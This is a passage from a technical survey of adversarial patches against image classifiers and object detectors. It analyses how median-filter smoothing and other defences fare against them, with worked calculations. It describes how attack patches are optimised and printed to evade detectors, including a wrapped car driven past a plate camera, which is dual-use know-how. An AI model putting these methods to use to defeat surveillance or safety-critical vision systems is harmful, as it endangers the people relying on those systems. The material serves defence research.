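# Spatial smoothing against adversarial patches, compared with defences that reconstruct the image

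## Adversarial patches and how defences against them are scored

An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image whose pixels an attacker sets freely to mislead a computer-vision model. The model may be an image classifier, which gives one label to a whole picture, or an object detector, which draws boxes around the things in a picture and labels each box. A printed sticker in the scene can be enough, so the attacker needs no access to the camera or the computer behind it. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) cite cases in which physical patches kept detectors from finding stop signs and people.

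Spatial smoothing, one of the oldest and least computationally demanding defences, replaces each pixel with a summary of its neighbours, usually their median, before the model processes the image. Generative reconstruction is newer and needs more computation. It uses a trained image generator to replace the patch with plausible content. *DIFFender* (Kang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested both defences against the same four attacks, and reconstruction preserved far more correct answers. Interpreting such a comparison requires knowing what the attacks do and what the scores measure.

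### What the attacker controls

Write x for the clean image, p for the attacker's pattern and M for the patch mask, a map of the image that is 1 on patch pixels and 0 elsewhere. The attacked image is

x_adv = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Where M is 0, the original pixel stays. Where M is 1, the pattern takes its place: a pixel of brightness 0.4 under a patch pixel of 0.9 becomes 0.9, and the 0.4 is gone. No defence can therefore subtract the attack and get the picture back. It has to do without those pixels or guess them.

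Earlier attacks changed every pixel slightly. They set x_adv = x + δ and kept every entry of δ below a small limit ε, so that a person would not notice the change. A patch attacker changes only a few pixels, but by any amount. Liu and colleagues make this explicit by setting ε = 1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which lets a pixel take any value. Patch tests instead limit the area that the attacker can change. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, used a 42 × 42 square on a 299 × 299 image, about 2% of the pixels. Kang and colleagues allowed 5%, which would be a square about 67 pixels wide on an image of that size.

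The two kinds of attack also differ in how well they work in the physical world. *DPatch* (2018) points out that changing all the pixels slightly is hardly feasible against a webcam or a car, since the attacker would have to get between the lens and the model. Whole-image noise can survive printing, however. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which printed pictures with such noise still fooled classifiers under different lighting. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) therefore goes too far in ruling this noise out for physical attacks on the grounds that changes of angle and light destroy its effect. But the experiments required printing the entire picture, whereas a patch can be placed in a scene that the attacker did not prepare.

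The rest of the threat model (the list of what an attacker may do and know) varies from test to test. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the model's outputs. Some tests let the attacker choose where the patch goes, and others place it at random. Most tests allow only one patch per image.

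### From random noise to a printed sticker

White-box attackers find p by gradient ascent. They start from an arbitrary pattern, paste it into an image, run the model and compute a loss that is large when the answer is wrong. They then work out how each patch pixel would have to change to raise the loss, nudge all of them in that direction, clip the values back into the valid range and start again:

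p ← clip( p + α · sign(∇ₚ Loss) )

Liu and colleagues ran 200 such steps with α = 0.01, enough for a pixel to cross the whole brightness range twice. Karmon and colleagues used a two-part loss that raises the model's score for the attacker's target class and lowers its score for whichever class currently scores highest.

A patch made this way for one image in one position is brittle. When Karmon and colleagues shifted theirs by a single pixel, the classifier went back to the right answer with high confidence. The remedy is to optimise over many situations at once. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the general method, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), and Brown and colleagues applied a variant of it to patches. Their patch maximises

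E [ log Pr( target class | A(p, x, l, t) ) ]

where A pastes patch p into image x at location l after a transformation t such as a rotation or a change of scale, and the average E runs over random images, locations and transformations. No single background or camera angle matters much to the result, so the pattern can go onto paper. Brown and colleagues printed theirs on an ordinary colour printer and laid it on a table beside a banana. The classifier's answer went from "banana" at 97% confidence to "toaster" at 99%.

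Printing makes the attack harder because printers distort colours. *Adversarial Sticker* (Wei, Guo and Yu, 2021) lists the usual countermeasures, which are a penalty that keeps the pattern smooth and another that keeps it to colours a printer can reproduce. Brown and colleagues used no such penalty, and on a third-party phone app their patch worked only when it filled a large part of the frame. *AdvScene* (2026), discussing how researchers evaluate patches, points out that the attacker cannot change a sticker once it is up, while distance, viewpoint and light keep changing. In physical tests of person detectors, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that patches weakened with distance, with the detector's score recovering from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to 9 metres.

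A public demonstration in August 2026 ran into the same difficulty. Bill Swearingen, a security researcher, worked with the YouTube channel Donut Media to cover a Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drive it past a number-plate camera made by the company Flock. Software developed the pattern over some 31 million trials, altering the design whenever a detector still recognised the object underneath, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). Swearingen declared the test a success, but Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) later reported that the camera still detected the car when only the bodywork was wrapped, and failed to trigger only after the team had covered the windows as well. Swearingen also told Fast Company that a pattern that beats one model often does not beat several (*AI security cameras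 are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*, 2026).

### Four attacks that recur in the tests

Kang and colleagues used four attacks in their comparison, which later sections refer to by their short names. The last two columns give the accuracy, in per cent, of two undefended classifiers under each attack, Inception-v3 (a convolutional network) and Swin-S (a transformer). Both classified every test image correctly before the attack.

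| Attack | What the attacker searches for | Access to the model | Inception-v3 | Swin-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvP | pattern, at a random position | gradients | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| LaVAN | pattern, at a random position | gradients | 8.2 | 3.5 |
| GDPA | pattern and position, for each image | gradients | 64.8 | 78.1 |
| RHDE | position and rotation of a real sticker | output scores | 39.8 | 51.6 |

AdvP is the original patch of Brown and colleagues. They think it works because a classifier must pick one label for a scene with several objects, and so learns to detect the most salient one; the patch is more salient than any real object. LaVAN, the attack of Karmon and colleagues, uses a similar method, but the patch is smaller and placed away from the main object. Their results don't fit the salience explanation well. When they computed which pixels would have to change to undo the error, much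 of the change often fell outside the patch, and in some images very little fell on it. A defence that locates the patch by finding the pixels that drove the decision could miss it in such cases.

Li and Ji (2021) introduced GDPA in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*. They train a generator network that takes an image and returns both a pattern and a place to put it, on the reasoning that different images have different weak spots. Once trained, the generator makes an attack in one pass, 40 to 50 times faster than step-by-step optimisation. They also let M take values between 0 and 1, so the patch can be semi-transparent. Li and Ji reported that fully visible patches covering 5% of the pixels fooled an ImageNet classifier on 99.7% of images. In the table above, GDPA fools Inception-v3 on only about 35% of images at the same patch size. Kang and colleagues say little about this difference except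 that GDPA may not be a strong attack. In their tests, a defence that scores 65% against GDPA is no better than having no defence.

In RHDE (Region based Heuristic Differential Evolution), from Wei and colleagues, the attacker takes an ordinary cartoon sticker and searches only for where to paste it on a face or a road sign and at what angle. In the formula, the pattern p is fixed and only M varies. Positions that work tend to cluster, so the evolutionary search keeps trying places near those that have already worked, using only the model's output scores. Position and angle survive printing better than exact colours do. In the most successful physical trial, the sticker fooled a face-recognition model on 98.46% of video frames while the wearer's head moved.

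### What a defence can do, and how to score it

All the defences compared here use pre-processing, which means they alter the image before passing it to an unchanged model. The alternatives are to retrain the model on attacked images, or to build a system with a mathematical guarantee against patches up to a stated size and number. A pre-processing defence can filter the whole image to try to break up the pattern wherever it is, look for a suspicious region and black it out or dampen it, or reconstruct the image by replacing the patch, or everything, with plausible natural content.

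Defences for classifiers are scored mainly on clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on unattacked images with the defence switched on, and robust accuracy, the same share on attacked images. Papers often report attack success rate, the share of attacked images on which the attacker gets the intended error, alongside these or in place of robust accuracy. No single measure is enough, as an invented example shows. Its figures are percentages, and the attacker wants one particular wrong label.

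| Invented defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5 | 90 |
| Light filter | 95 | 10 | 80 |
| Heavy blur | 40 | 35 | 2 |
| Plain grey in place of every image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removal of the patch alone | 90 | 80 | 4 |

The grey screen scores best on attack success rate. Heavy blur has three times the robust accuracy of the light filter, but it causes most unattacked images to be misclassified. If a fraction q of incoming images carries a patch, overall accuracy is (1 − q) × clean + q × robust, and on these figures the blur beats the light filter only when q exceeds 69%. Even the good defence in the bottom row loses more correct answers than it saves unless more than about 12% of images are attacked. This calculation treats all mistakes as equal, although missing a stop sign that an attacker has hidden is worse than mislabelling a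 dog.

Attack success rate also depends on how "success" is defined. Karmon and colleagues tested one set of patches, with pixel values in the normal range, on images the patches had not been trained on. The classifier ranked the target class first with at least 90% confidence in 28.3% of attempts, and ranked it first at any confidence in 74.1%. It no longer predicted the correct class in 78.9%.

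Clean accuracy depends on the choice of test images. Kang and colleagues tested defences on 512 images that the undefended classifiers already got right, so a clean accuracy of 73% in their tests means that the defence caused errors on the other 27%. With a sample this size, chance alone can move a score near 50% by about four points either way, so small gaps between defences deserve little weight.

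Object detectors need a different measure because one image may contain many objects. A detected box counts as correct if its label is right and it overlaps a true box enough, usually with an intersection over union (the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together) of at least 0.5. Accepting boxes with lower confidence scores finds more objects but also adds more false detections. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off in one number for a single class of object, and mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over all classes. Higher scores are better. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, Liu and colleagues' undefended detector scored 49.0% mAP on clean images and about 14% when each image contained a 100 × 100 patch.

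Zheng and colleagues compared nine defences and found that how accurately a defence outlines the patch is a poor measure of how well it stops attacks. NAPGuard, a trained patch detector, produced the most accurate masks, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, whose masks were only average.

### Whether the attacker has planned for the defence

Let f be the model, D the defence, and x_adv the image with patch p applied. In a non-adaptive attack, the attacker ignores D and chooses p to make f(x_adv) wrong, and the tester then measures f(D(x_adv)). In an adaptive attack, the attacker chooses p to make f(D(x_adv)) wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires that the attacker move after the defender has completely specified the defence, and that only the threat model limit what the attacker may try.

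Whether the attacker accounts for the defence can decide the result. A patch tuned to the undefended model may rely on fine detail that almost any processing would disrupt, so a defence may score well in a non-adaptive test only because the attacker made no attempt to get past it. An adaptive attacker can treat the defence as one more transformation that the patch has to survive, like a change of scale or poor printing.

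Adaptive tests can be weak too. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had passed adaptive tests by their own inventors, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one with attacks designed for it. Those defences dealt with perturbations limited in size rather than patches in particular, but the warning also applies to patch defences. A published robust accuracy is an upper bound, because it is measured against the best attack tried so far and a stronger one could lower it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* suggests tightening this bound by running several attacks and counting an image as safe only if all of them fail on it. If two attacks each fool a different 30% of the images, accuracy is 70% against either attack alone but 40% when they are scored together.

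Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks bypassed many patch defences. One that held up, PAD, relies on a large segmentation model, and they attribute its resistance to the difficulty of optimising gradients through that model. By the standard of Tramèr and colleagues, this explanation does not show that PAD is safe and is a reason to try a gradient-free attack.

Kang and colleagues used both adaptive and non-adaptive attacks in their tests. They ran AdvP and LaVAN adaptively, using Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to approximate the gradient of any defence that has no usable one. They ran GDPA and RHDE non-adaptively, so every score against those two measures performance against an attacker who did not account for the defence.

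## Spatial smoothing and the methods it is confused with

Many image filters count as spatial smoothing, but in tests of patch defences the term usually means a median filter. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, define it exactly. Their toolbox is an open-source Python library of attacks and defences, and its spatial smoothing module replaces every value in the image as follows:

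x_ijk ← median { x_i′j′k : i − ⌊w/2⌋ ≤ i′ ≤ i + ⌈w/2⌉ − 1, j − ⌊w/2⌋ ≤ j′ ≤ j + ⌈w/2⌉ − 1 }

i and j are the pixel's horizontal and vertical positions, k is the colour channel (red, green or blue) and w is the window size. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ round down and ⌈ ⌉ round up. With w = 3, the window extends one pixel in each direction and contains nine values. At the border of the image, the filter mirrors the image to supply the missing values. The filter needs no training.

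Take one colour channel and a 3 × 3 window with these values:

```
0.20  0.22  0.21
0.23  0.95  0.24
0.22  0.25  0.80
```

In order, the nine values in the window are 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 0.22, 0.23, 0.24, 0.25, 0.80 and 0.95. The median, 0.23, replaces the 0.95 in the centre. An average would have given 0.37. Raising the centre to 1.00 or lowering it to 0.30 would leave the median at 0.23, because only the ranking matters. Up to four of the nine values can be anything, and the median still lies within the range of the other five. This protection fails once an attacker controls five values, and a patch wider than the window can cover all nine.

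Taking the median of each channel separately can produce a colour that no pixel in the window had. If a window holds three pure red, three pure green and three pure blue pixels, each channel contains six zeros and three ones, so all three medians are zero and the output is black. The later patch defence Filtered-ViT avoids this by using a vector median filter, which always returns one of the colours in the window.

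### From feature squeezing to patch tests

Engineers had long used the median filter to remove salt-and-pepper noise, the stray black and white pixels that a faulty sensor or a bad connection leaves in a picture. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) used it to defend against adversarial images, and they credit Osadchy and colleagues with suggesting the same thing independently. They argued that images carry far more detail than a classifier needs and that an attacker can exploit the surplus, so "squeezing" removes some of it.

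"Feature Squeezing" tested two kinds of squeezer, spatial smoothing and bit-depth reduction, which rounds each pixel value to a coarser scale. With 4 bits, values between 0 and 1 are rounded to 16 levels spaced 1/15 apart. Both 0.21 and 0.19 become 0.20, so an attacker's change from one to the other disappears, but a change from 0.21 to 0.95 survives almost intact.

Xu and colleagues ran the classifier on the original image and on squeezed copies, and flagged the image as an attack if the predictions differed by more than a threshold. They explicitly declined to propose either squeezer alone as a defence, since an attacker could plan for it. Patch tests that put a median filter in front of a classifier and count the correct answers therefore use one part of a detector as if it were a complete method of repairing the image.

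None of the eleven attacks in the original tests was a patch attack. Several changed nearly every pixel by a tiny amount, and it is tempting to conclude that the filter was designed for that kind of noise and nothing else. But its best results came elsewhere. One attack, by Carlini and Wagner, altered only 0.3% to 0.5% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, some of them by about nine tenths of the brightness range. It reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, and a 2 × 2 median filter brought it back to 85%. Bit-depth reduction to 4 bits managed 38% or 67%, depending on the attacker's target class. Against the fast gradient sign method, which shifts almost every pixel slightly, the same median filter reached only 22%. (All these figures come from 100 images that the classifier had got right before the attack. On ordinary unattacked images, the filter lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 65.4%.)

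These results do not show that the median filter works against a patch, even though a patch also consists of relatively few pixels with large changes. The pixels altered by Carlini and Wagner's attack are mostly scattered among untouched ones, which form the majority in each window and so determine the median. The pixels of a patch are adjacent, so they can form the majority in a window themselves.

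The two attackers also differ in how small they try to keep their changes. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), a short follow-up on the 2 × 2 filter, attributes part of the filter's success to the attacks changing the image as little as possible, so that a little smoothing undoes them. A patch attacker has no reason to make such small changes. The detector in the original work also owed much of its resistance to a limit on how far each pixel could change, which patch attackers do not face. When Xu and colleagues ran an attack that took the detector into account, on images of handwritten digits, it succeeded 68% of the time if it could change pixels by any amount and 1% of the time if no pixel could change by more than 0.3.

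The 2 × 2 window often used in this work has no central pixel. The standard implementation replaces the lower-right pixel with the larger of the window's two middle values. This removes a lone bright or dark pixel and two dark pixels side by side, but two bright pixels side by side leave a bright trace.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the filter's next prominent test, a contest that Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. The limit on how far attackers could shift each pixel varied between 4 and 16 steps out of 255, so this too tested faint noise over the whole image. Yerkebulan Berdibekov came fourth among 107 defences by putting a 2 × 2 median filter in front of several adversarially trained models, which had seen attacked images during training. The entry scored 0.912 and the winner 0.953,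 on a scale where 1 means classifying every attacked image correctly.

Berdibekov's own experiments suggest that the filter did not clean the images. In front of an ordinary Inception-v4 classifier, it barely changed the error rate, which went from 80.6% to 75.6% under one set of attacks and from 21.9% to 22.5% under another. In front of a group of four adversarially trained models, it cut the error rate from 100% to 39.4%, but only against attacks computed on those same models without the filter. Against attacks computed on ordinary models, it raised the error rate from 28.8% to 35.0%. The most likely explanation for the drop is that the attacks were tuned so closely to the four models that a slight blur made them less effective. During the competition, other entrants began smoothing their perturbations in advance, and the best of these attacks fooled filter-based defences 50% to 60% of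 the time.

The filter then became a baseline for patch defences, probably because it is convenient. It works in front of any model, requires no retraining and does not need the patch's location. By version 1.0.0, the toolbox of Nicolae and colleagues included both the filter and the original adversarial patch attack, so anyone with a new defence could add the comparison in a few lines of code. Kang and colleagues used the filter as a baseline for their reconstruction method.

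The toolbox also uses "feature squeezing" more narrowly than Xu and colleagues, who applied it to both bit-depth reduction and smoothing. In the toolbox, the term means bit-depth reduction alone, and "spatial smoothing" means the median filter alone. A row labelled "feature squeezing" in a table of patch results may therefore involve no median filter.

### Other image filters

Four other filters are common, and each calculates some kind of average. The mean filter weights every pixel in the window equally. Gaussian blur gives a pixel at distance d a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), so near neighbours count for more. The bilateral filter, which Paris, Kornprobst and colleagues explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Bilateral Filtering and its Applications*, multiplies that weight by a second one that depends on brightness:

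BF[I]_p = (1/W_p) Σ_q G_σs(‖p − q‖) · G_σr(I_p − I_q) · I_q

I_p is the brightness at position p, the sum runs over neighbouring positions q, both G's are Gaussian curves, and W_p scales the weights so they add up to 1. A neighbour gets a large weight only if it is close by and similar in brightness. Non-local means searches a larger area for pixels whose surroundings look alike and averages those pixels.

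The table shows the calculated effect of each filter on a straight vertical edge between brightness 0.2 and 0.8, and on a single pixel of 0.8 on a background of 0.2. The local filters use a 3 × 3 window, with σ = σs = 1 and σr = 0.1.

| Filter | Pixels on either side of the edge | Isolated bright pixel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Gaussian | 0.36 and 0.64 | 0.32 |
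| Bilateral | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Non-local means | 0.20 and 0.80 | about 0.80 |
| Median | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.20 |

Only the median filter removes the bright pixel and keeps the edge sharp. The mean and Gaussian filters soften the edge and dilute the pixel by spreading some of its brightness over its neighbours. The bilateral filter keeps both the edge and the pixel. A brightness gap of 0.6 multiplies a neighbour's weight by e⁻¹⁸, about one in 66 million, so the pixel barely changes. A larger σr would give the neighbours more weight, but it would also blur edges as Gaussian blur does. Non-local means preserves the pixel because nothing else in the picture has similar surroundings.

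Test results follow the same pattern. Against Carlini and Wagner's few-pixel attack on the small CIFAR-10 images, Xu and colleagues measured 85% to 88% accuracy with the median filter and 11% with non-local means. In a similar comparison at the same settings, *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception* (Wei and Liu, 2020) reported 84% to 86% for the median filter and 5% to 11% for non-local means.

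Their results also show that little of the filter's success against other attacks depended on taking a median. Averaged over nine attacks on ImageNet photographs, a 3 × 3 median filter gave 63.7% accuracy, and rotating the picture by six degrees gave 66.6%. Rotation only moves the image away from the exact arrangement of pixels the attacker had optimised for, without removing any noise. On the few-pixel attack, the median filter still did better, with 79% to 82% accuracy against 72% to 74% for rotation.

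The median filter also damages clean images. A bright line one pixel wide fills only three of the nine places in a 3 × 3 window, so it vanishes. The window centred on the corner pixel of a bright square contains four bright pixels and five dark ones, so the corner turns dark. The result at the edge in the table does not hold for every image either. *Does median filtering truly preserve edges better than linear filtering?* (2009) proves that median filtering does not always preserve edges better. When every pixel carries a constant level of noise, the median and ordinary averaging have similar worst-case errors, and the median performs clearly better only as the noise becomes very small. The example in the table has no noise, which is the most favourable case for the median.

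### Methods that smooth predictions

Three defences have "smoothing" in their names but combine a model's outputs rather than neighbouring pixels. Unlike a median filter, all three are designed to provide a mathematical guarantee against attacks up to a stated size.

Randomised smoothing, which the toolbox of Nicolae and colleagues also includes, makes many copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each and returns the class that the model predicts most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the top class wins with probability p_A and the runner-up with p_B, then the answer cannot change as long as the attack is smaller than

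R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of an attack here is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is about 1.2. A patch covering 5% of a 299 × 299 colour image contains some 13,400 values, and if it changes each by 0.5, its L2 norm is about 58. The guarantee is useful against faint noise but says nothing about a patch of this kind.

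Derandomised smoothing is designed for patches. The model receives only a narrow band or small block of the image at a time, with the rest blanked out, and votes on the class. There are few enough positions to try them all and count the votes, so the defence needs no random sampling, hence the name. A patch m pixels wide can touch at most m + s − 1 vertical bands of width s. Each band it touches can move one vote from the leading class to the runner-up, so the result is safe if the lead exceeds 2(m + s − 1) votes. On an image 299 pixels wide, with a 42-pixel patch and 25-pixel bands, the lead must exceed 132 of the 299 votes. The defence lowers accuracy on clean images because the model never receives a whole object at once.

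The third method, median smoothing of detector outputs, is the easiest to mistake for a median filter. It runs the detector on many noisy copies of the image and takes the median of each box coordinate across the copies. A vote makes little sense for coordinates that differ slightly between copies, and a few badly misplaced boxes would distort an average. If the attack's L2 norm is no larger than σ, the median coordinate on the attacked image must lie between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the detector's coordinates on noisy copies of the clean image. As with randomised smoothing, the guarantee depends on a limit on the L2 norm, which a patch can easily exceed.

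## What a median window does to the pixels of a patch

A 3 × 3 median filter can tolerate up to four bad values in its window. More generally, a window whose side w is odd holds w² values, and the median can tolerate up to (w² − 1)/2 bad ones. An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can push it to any value. The breakdown point is zero for the average, because one sufficiently extreme value can move it anywhere, and one half for the median. No estimate can do better than one half, because once the bad values outnumber the good ones, there is no way to tell from the values alone which group is which.

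A median window protects less as the attacker controls more of its values, even before the protection fails completely. If the attacker controls one of nine values, the median must lie between the fourth and fifth darkest of the eight clean values. If the attacker controls four, the median can lie anywhere between the darkest and brightest of the five clean values.

### A patch 67 pixels wide

On a 299 × 299 image, a square patch covering 5% of the area is about 67 pixels wide and contains 4,489 pixels. With w = 3, the window lies wholly inside the patch for 65² = 4,225 of these pixels, or 94%. For those pixels, the filter can only replace one of the attacker's values with another.

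The other 264 pixels form the rim. Along the sides, each window contains six patch pixels and three clean ones, so the patch still has the majority. Clean pixels have the majority only at the four corners, so a plain white patch on a black background loses just those four pixels on the first pass of the filter. Further passes change nothing.

For clean pixels to hold the majority at the centre of the patch, the window must contain the whole patch and more than 4,489 other pixels:

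w² − 67² > 67², so w > 67√2 ≈ 94.8

The smallest odd-width window that can contain the whole patch and still have more clean pixels than patch pixels is 95 pixels wide and covers a tenth of the image. It gives only slight protection. It holds 4,536 clean pixels and 4,489 from the patch, so an attacker who makes the patch white can push the median up to the 4,513th clean value, counting from the darkest. Only 23 clean pixels are brighter. To keep the output within the middle half of the clean values, the window would have to be 117 pixels wide, so that the patch fills less than a third of it.

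A window 95 pixels wide would also erase most of the scene. A plain object 67 pixels square fills the same share of the window as the patch, so it would vanish too.

A patch in the corner of the image is even harder to remove, because the mirroring at the border surrounds the corner with copies of the patch and raises the required window to about 190 pixels. Karmon and colleagues put their single-image patches near the corners, but they did so because a patch there is less likely to cover the main object.

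### What changes inside the patch

The median of black and white values is the colour of the majority, so black-and-white patterns show how much the filter can rearrange the attacker's pixels. The median depends only on the order of the values, so a pattern in two similar greys changes at exactly the same pixels as it would in black and white.

The table shows the calculated effect of one pass, away from the edge of the patch. Ties in the 2 × 2 window again go to the brighter value.

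| Pattern | w = 2 | w = 3 | w = 5 | w = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated white dots on black | vanish | vanish | vanish | vanish |
| Random noise, half black and half white | 31% of pixels flip | 36% flip | 42% flip | 44% flip |
| Stripes one pixel wide | all white | invert | unchanged | invert |
| Stripes two pixels wide | white stripes widen | unchanged | invert | invert |
| Stripes three pixels wide | white stripes widen | unchanged | unchanged | invert |
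| Checkerboard of single pixels | all white | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

In random noise with w = 3, a pixel flips if no more than three of its eight neighbours share its colour. Of the 256 equally likely arrangements of the neighbours, 1 + 8 + 28 + 56 = 93 meet that condition, or 36%. A pixel in a one-pixel vertical stripe always meets it, since only the neighbours directly above and below match, so the black and white stripes swap colours. In a two-pixel stripe, each pixel's window contains six pixels of its own colour and three of the other, so the pixel keeps its colour.

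A median window leaves the checkerboard unchanged because pixels matching the centre are in the majority by one. With w = 3, the centre and its four diagonal neighbours outnumber the other four pixels, and with w = 5 the count is 13 to 12. *Multivariate Medians for Image and Shape Analysis* (Welk, 2019) gives the checkerboard as a worst case because it stays the same under a square median window of any odd size. The paper's other worst case is the one-pixel stripe pattern, said to invert at every pass. The table shows that the stripes invert with windows of 3 and 7 but not 5.

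Repeated filtering does not remove these exceptions. A pattern that a median filter leaves unchanged is called a root signal, and an image filtered many times may settle into one. According to *Amoeba Techniques for Shape and Texture Analysis* (2014), this happens sooner with smaller windows, so repeated passes with a 3 × 3 window do not have the same effect as using a large window.

Whether a median filter alters a pattern depends on the pattern's arrangement and the size of the window, not just on how fine the detail is. The filter changes a pixel when most of the pixels in its window are brighter than it, or most are darker. A checkerboard has the finest detail an image can hold, yet no window of odd width alters it. A 5 × 5 window inverts two-pixel stripes but leaves the finer one-pixel stripes intact.

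### Patches that depend on exact pixel values

The filter can still defeat a patch without restoring any of the image underneath. Suppose each pixel of a noisy patch adds the same amount to the score of the attacker's target class, and a flipped pixel subtracts that amount instead. After a 3 × 3 filter, 163 pixels in every 256 raise the score and 93 lower it, so the net increase is 70/256, or 27%, of what it was before filtering. With w = 5 it is 16%. At w = 3, a patch of one-pixel stripes would lower the score by as much as it had raised it before filtering, while a patch of two-pixel stripes would keep its full effect.

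Real networks do not add up pixels so simply, but the calculation shows how a patch can keep all its colours and lose most of its effect. If the attacker ignores the defence, the patch may also have little margin for losing effect. Karmon and colleagues stopped optimising a single-image patch once the classifier gave the target class 90% confidence, and *Local Gradients Smoothing* stopped at 99%. Neither procedure rewards a patch for keeping its effect after the pixels change.

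The single-image patches of Karmon and colleagues are an extreme case, because they failed when shifted by one pixel. A median filter can have the same effect as such a shift, since inverting one-pixel stripes is the same as moving them by one pixel. Karmon and colleagues also trained patches on random images and positions. In a version whose pixel values could exceed the normal range, these patches produced the target class with at least 90% confidence at 83% of the positions tested, and prevented the correct answer at 97%. Such patches do not depend on an exact position, but they may still depend on fine texture, which a shift leaves intact and a median filter can break up.

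It is unclear how much of a patch's effect comes from its texture. *Local Gradients Smoothing* describes both LaVAN and the original adversarial patch as concentrated high-frequency noise, in which brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. But Karmon and colleagues noticed that many of their transferable patches resembled a miniature picture of the target class, with its fur, eyes and overall shape. A 3 × 3 filter would blur the fur but leave the eyes and outline recognisable if they were more than a few pixels across.

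An experiment on person detectors suggests that a filter could recover most of the lost detections just by turning the patch's pattern into harmless noise. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) digitally placed patches over people in photographs. At a fixed detection threshold, the detector found 26% of the people behind the best optimised patch and 87% of those behind a patch of random noise. It would still miss the remaining 13% after filtering, because the patch would still cover part of the person.

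### Smooth patches, stickers and flat patches

Attackers who print their patches have reasons of their own to avoid fine texture. The usual method is to add a total-variation penalty to the loss that the optimiser minimises. Thys and colleagues define it as

L_tv = Σ √[ (p_i,j − p_i+1,j)² + (p_i,j − p_i,j+1)² ]

where p_i,j is the brightness of the patch at position (i, j) and the sum runs over the whole patch. Each term compares a pixel with two of its neighbours. In black and white, a checkerboard scores 1.41 per pixel, random noise averages 0.85, one-pixel stripes score 1.00 and two-pixel stripes 0.50. A smooth ramp from black to white across 67 pixels scores only about 0.015. The penalty thus discourages noise and thin stripes, which a 3 × 3 median filter would disrupt. It also discourages the checkerboard, which the filter would leave alone, so a high total variation does not by itself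 mean that a patch is vulnerable to the filter.

The main purpose of the penalty is to help a patch survive being captured by a camera. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) explains that a camera captures regions of similar colour more clearly than many differently coloured pixels packed together. *DAP* (2023) adds that sampling noise can obscure extreme differences between adjacent pixels. Recent attacks still use the penalty, including *CDUPatch* (2025) against paired visible-light and infrared detectors and *AdvSerial* (2026) against pedestrian detectors mounted on roadside infrastructure. None of these reasons involves a median filter, but patches made with the penalty should resist one better.

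The median filter leaves smooth shading almost unchanged. Where brightness changes at a steady rate across the window, each neighbour brighter than the centre pixel has an opposite neighbour darker by the same amount. The centre pixel is already the median, so it keeps its value.

Curved edges, unlike straight ones, move inwards, but only slightly. Welk reports a theorem by Guichard and Morel that, for very small circular windows, one pass shifts an edge by about ρ²/(6R), where ρ is the radius of the window and R the radius of the curve. A 3 × 3 window has the same area as a circle with a radius of 1.7 pixels, so an edge that curves with a radius of 20 pixels would shift by about 0.02 pixels. This is only a rough estimate, because the theorem assumes a smooth image that isn't divided into pixels.

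Training a patch for the physical world also helps it survive the filter. Thys and colleagues rotated their patch by up to 20 degrees during training, changed its size, brightness and contrast, and added random noise. Rotation and resizing blend neighbouring pixels, so a pattern that relied on exact values would have lost its effect during training. But the penalty is only one term in the total loss, and attackers set its weight by trial and error, so a patch trained with it can still contain some texture that the filter would alter.

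Ordinary stickers, such as those in the RHDE attack of Wei and colleagues, should lose even less. The filter may remove a thin outline or a small highlight, but it barely affects the sticker's position, angle or main areas of colour. The position also doesn't have to be exact to the pixel, since the successful positions formed clusters on more than 96% of the faces that the sticker could disguise.

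A median window leaves the interior of a single-shade patch unchanged, because the median of equal values is that value. Wei, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, cut their patches from heat-insulating material that appears as an almost uniform grey to an infrared camera. The attacker chooses only the patch's outline and position. The filter can round the corners and remove any part narrower than half the window, but in the paper's test it reduced attack success by only eight percentage points. Infrared attackers have little choice but to use simple shapes, because heat spreads and thermal cameras have low resolution. For this reason, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, built their patches from smooth curved blocks.

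### Choosing the window size

*A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) notes that the window can range from one pixel, which changes nothing, to the whole image. The next table shows what a defender gains and loses between those limits. The two middle columns are for the 67 × 67 patch. The last two give the largest plain shapes, in pixels, that one pass removes from a contrasting background.

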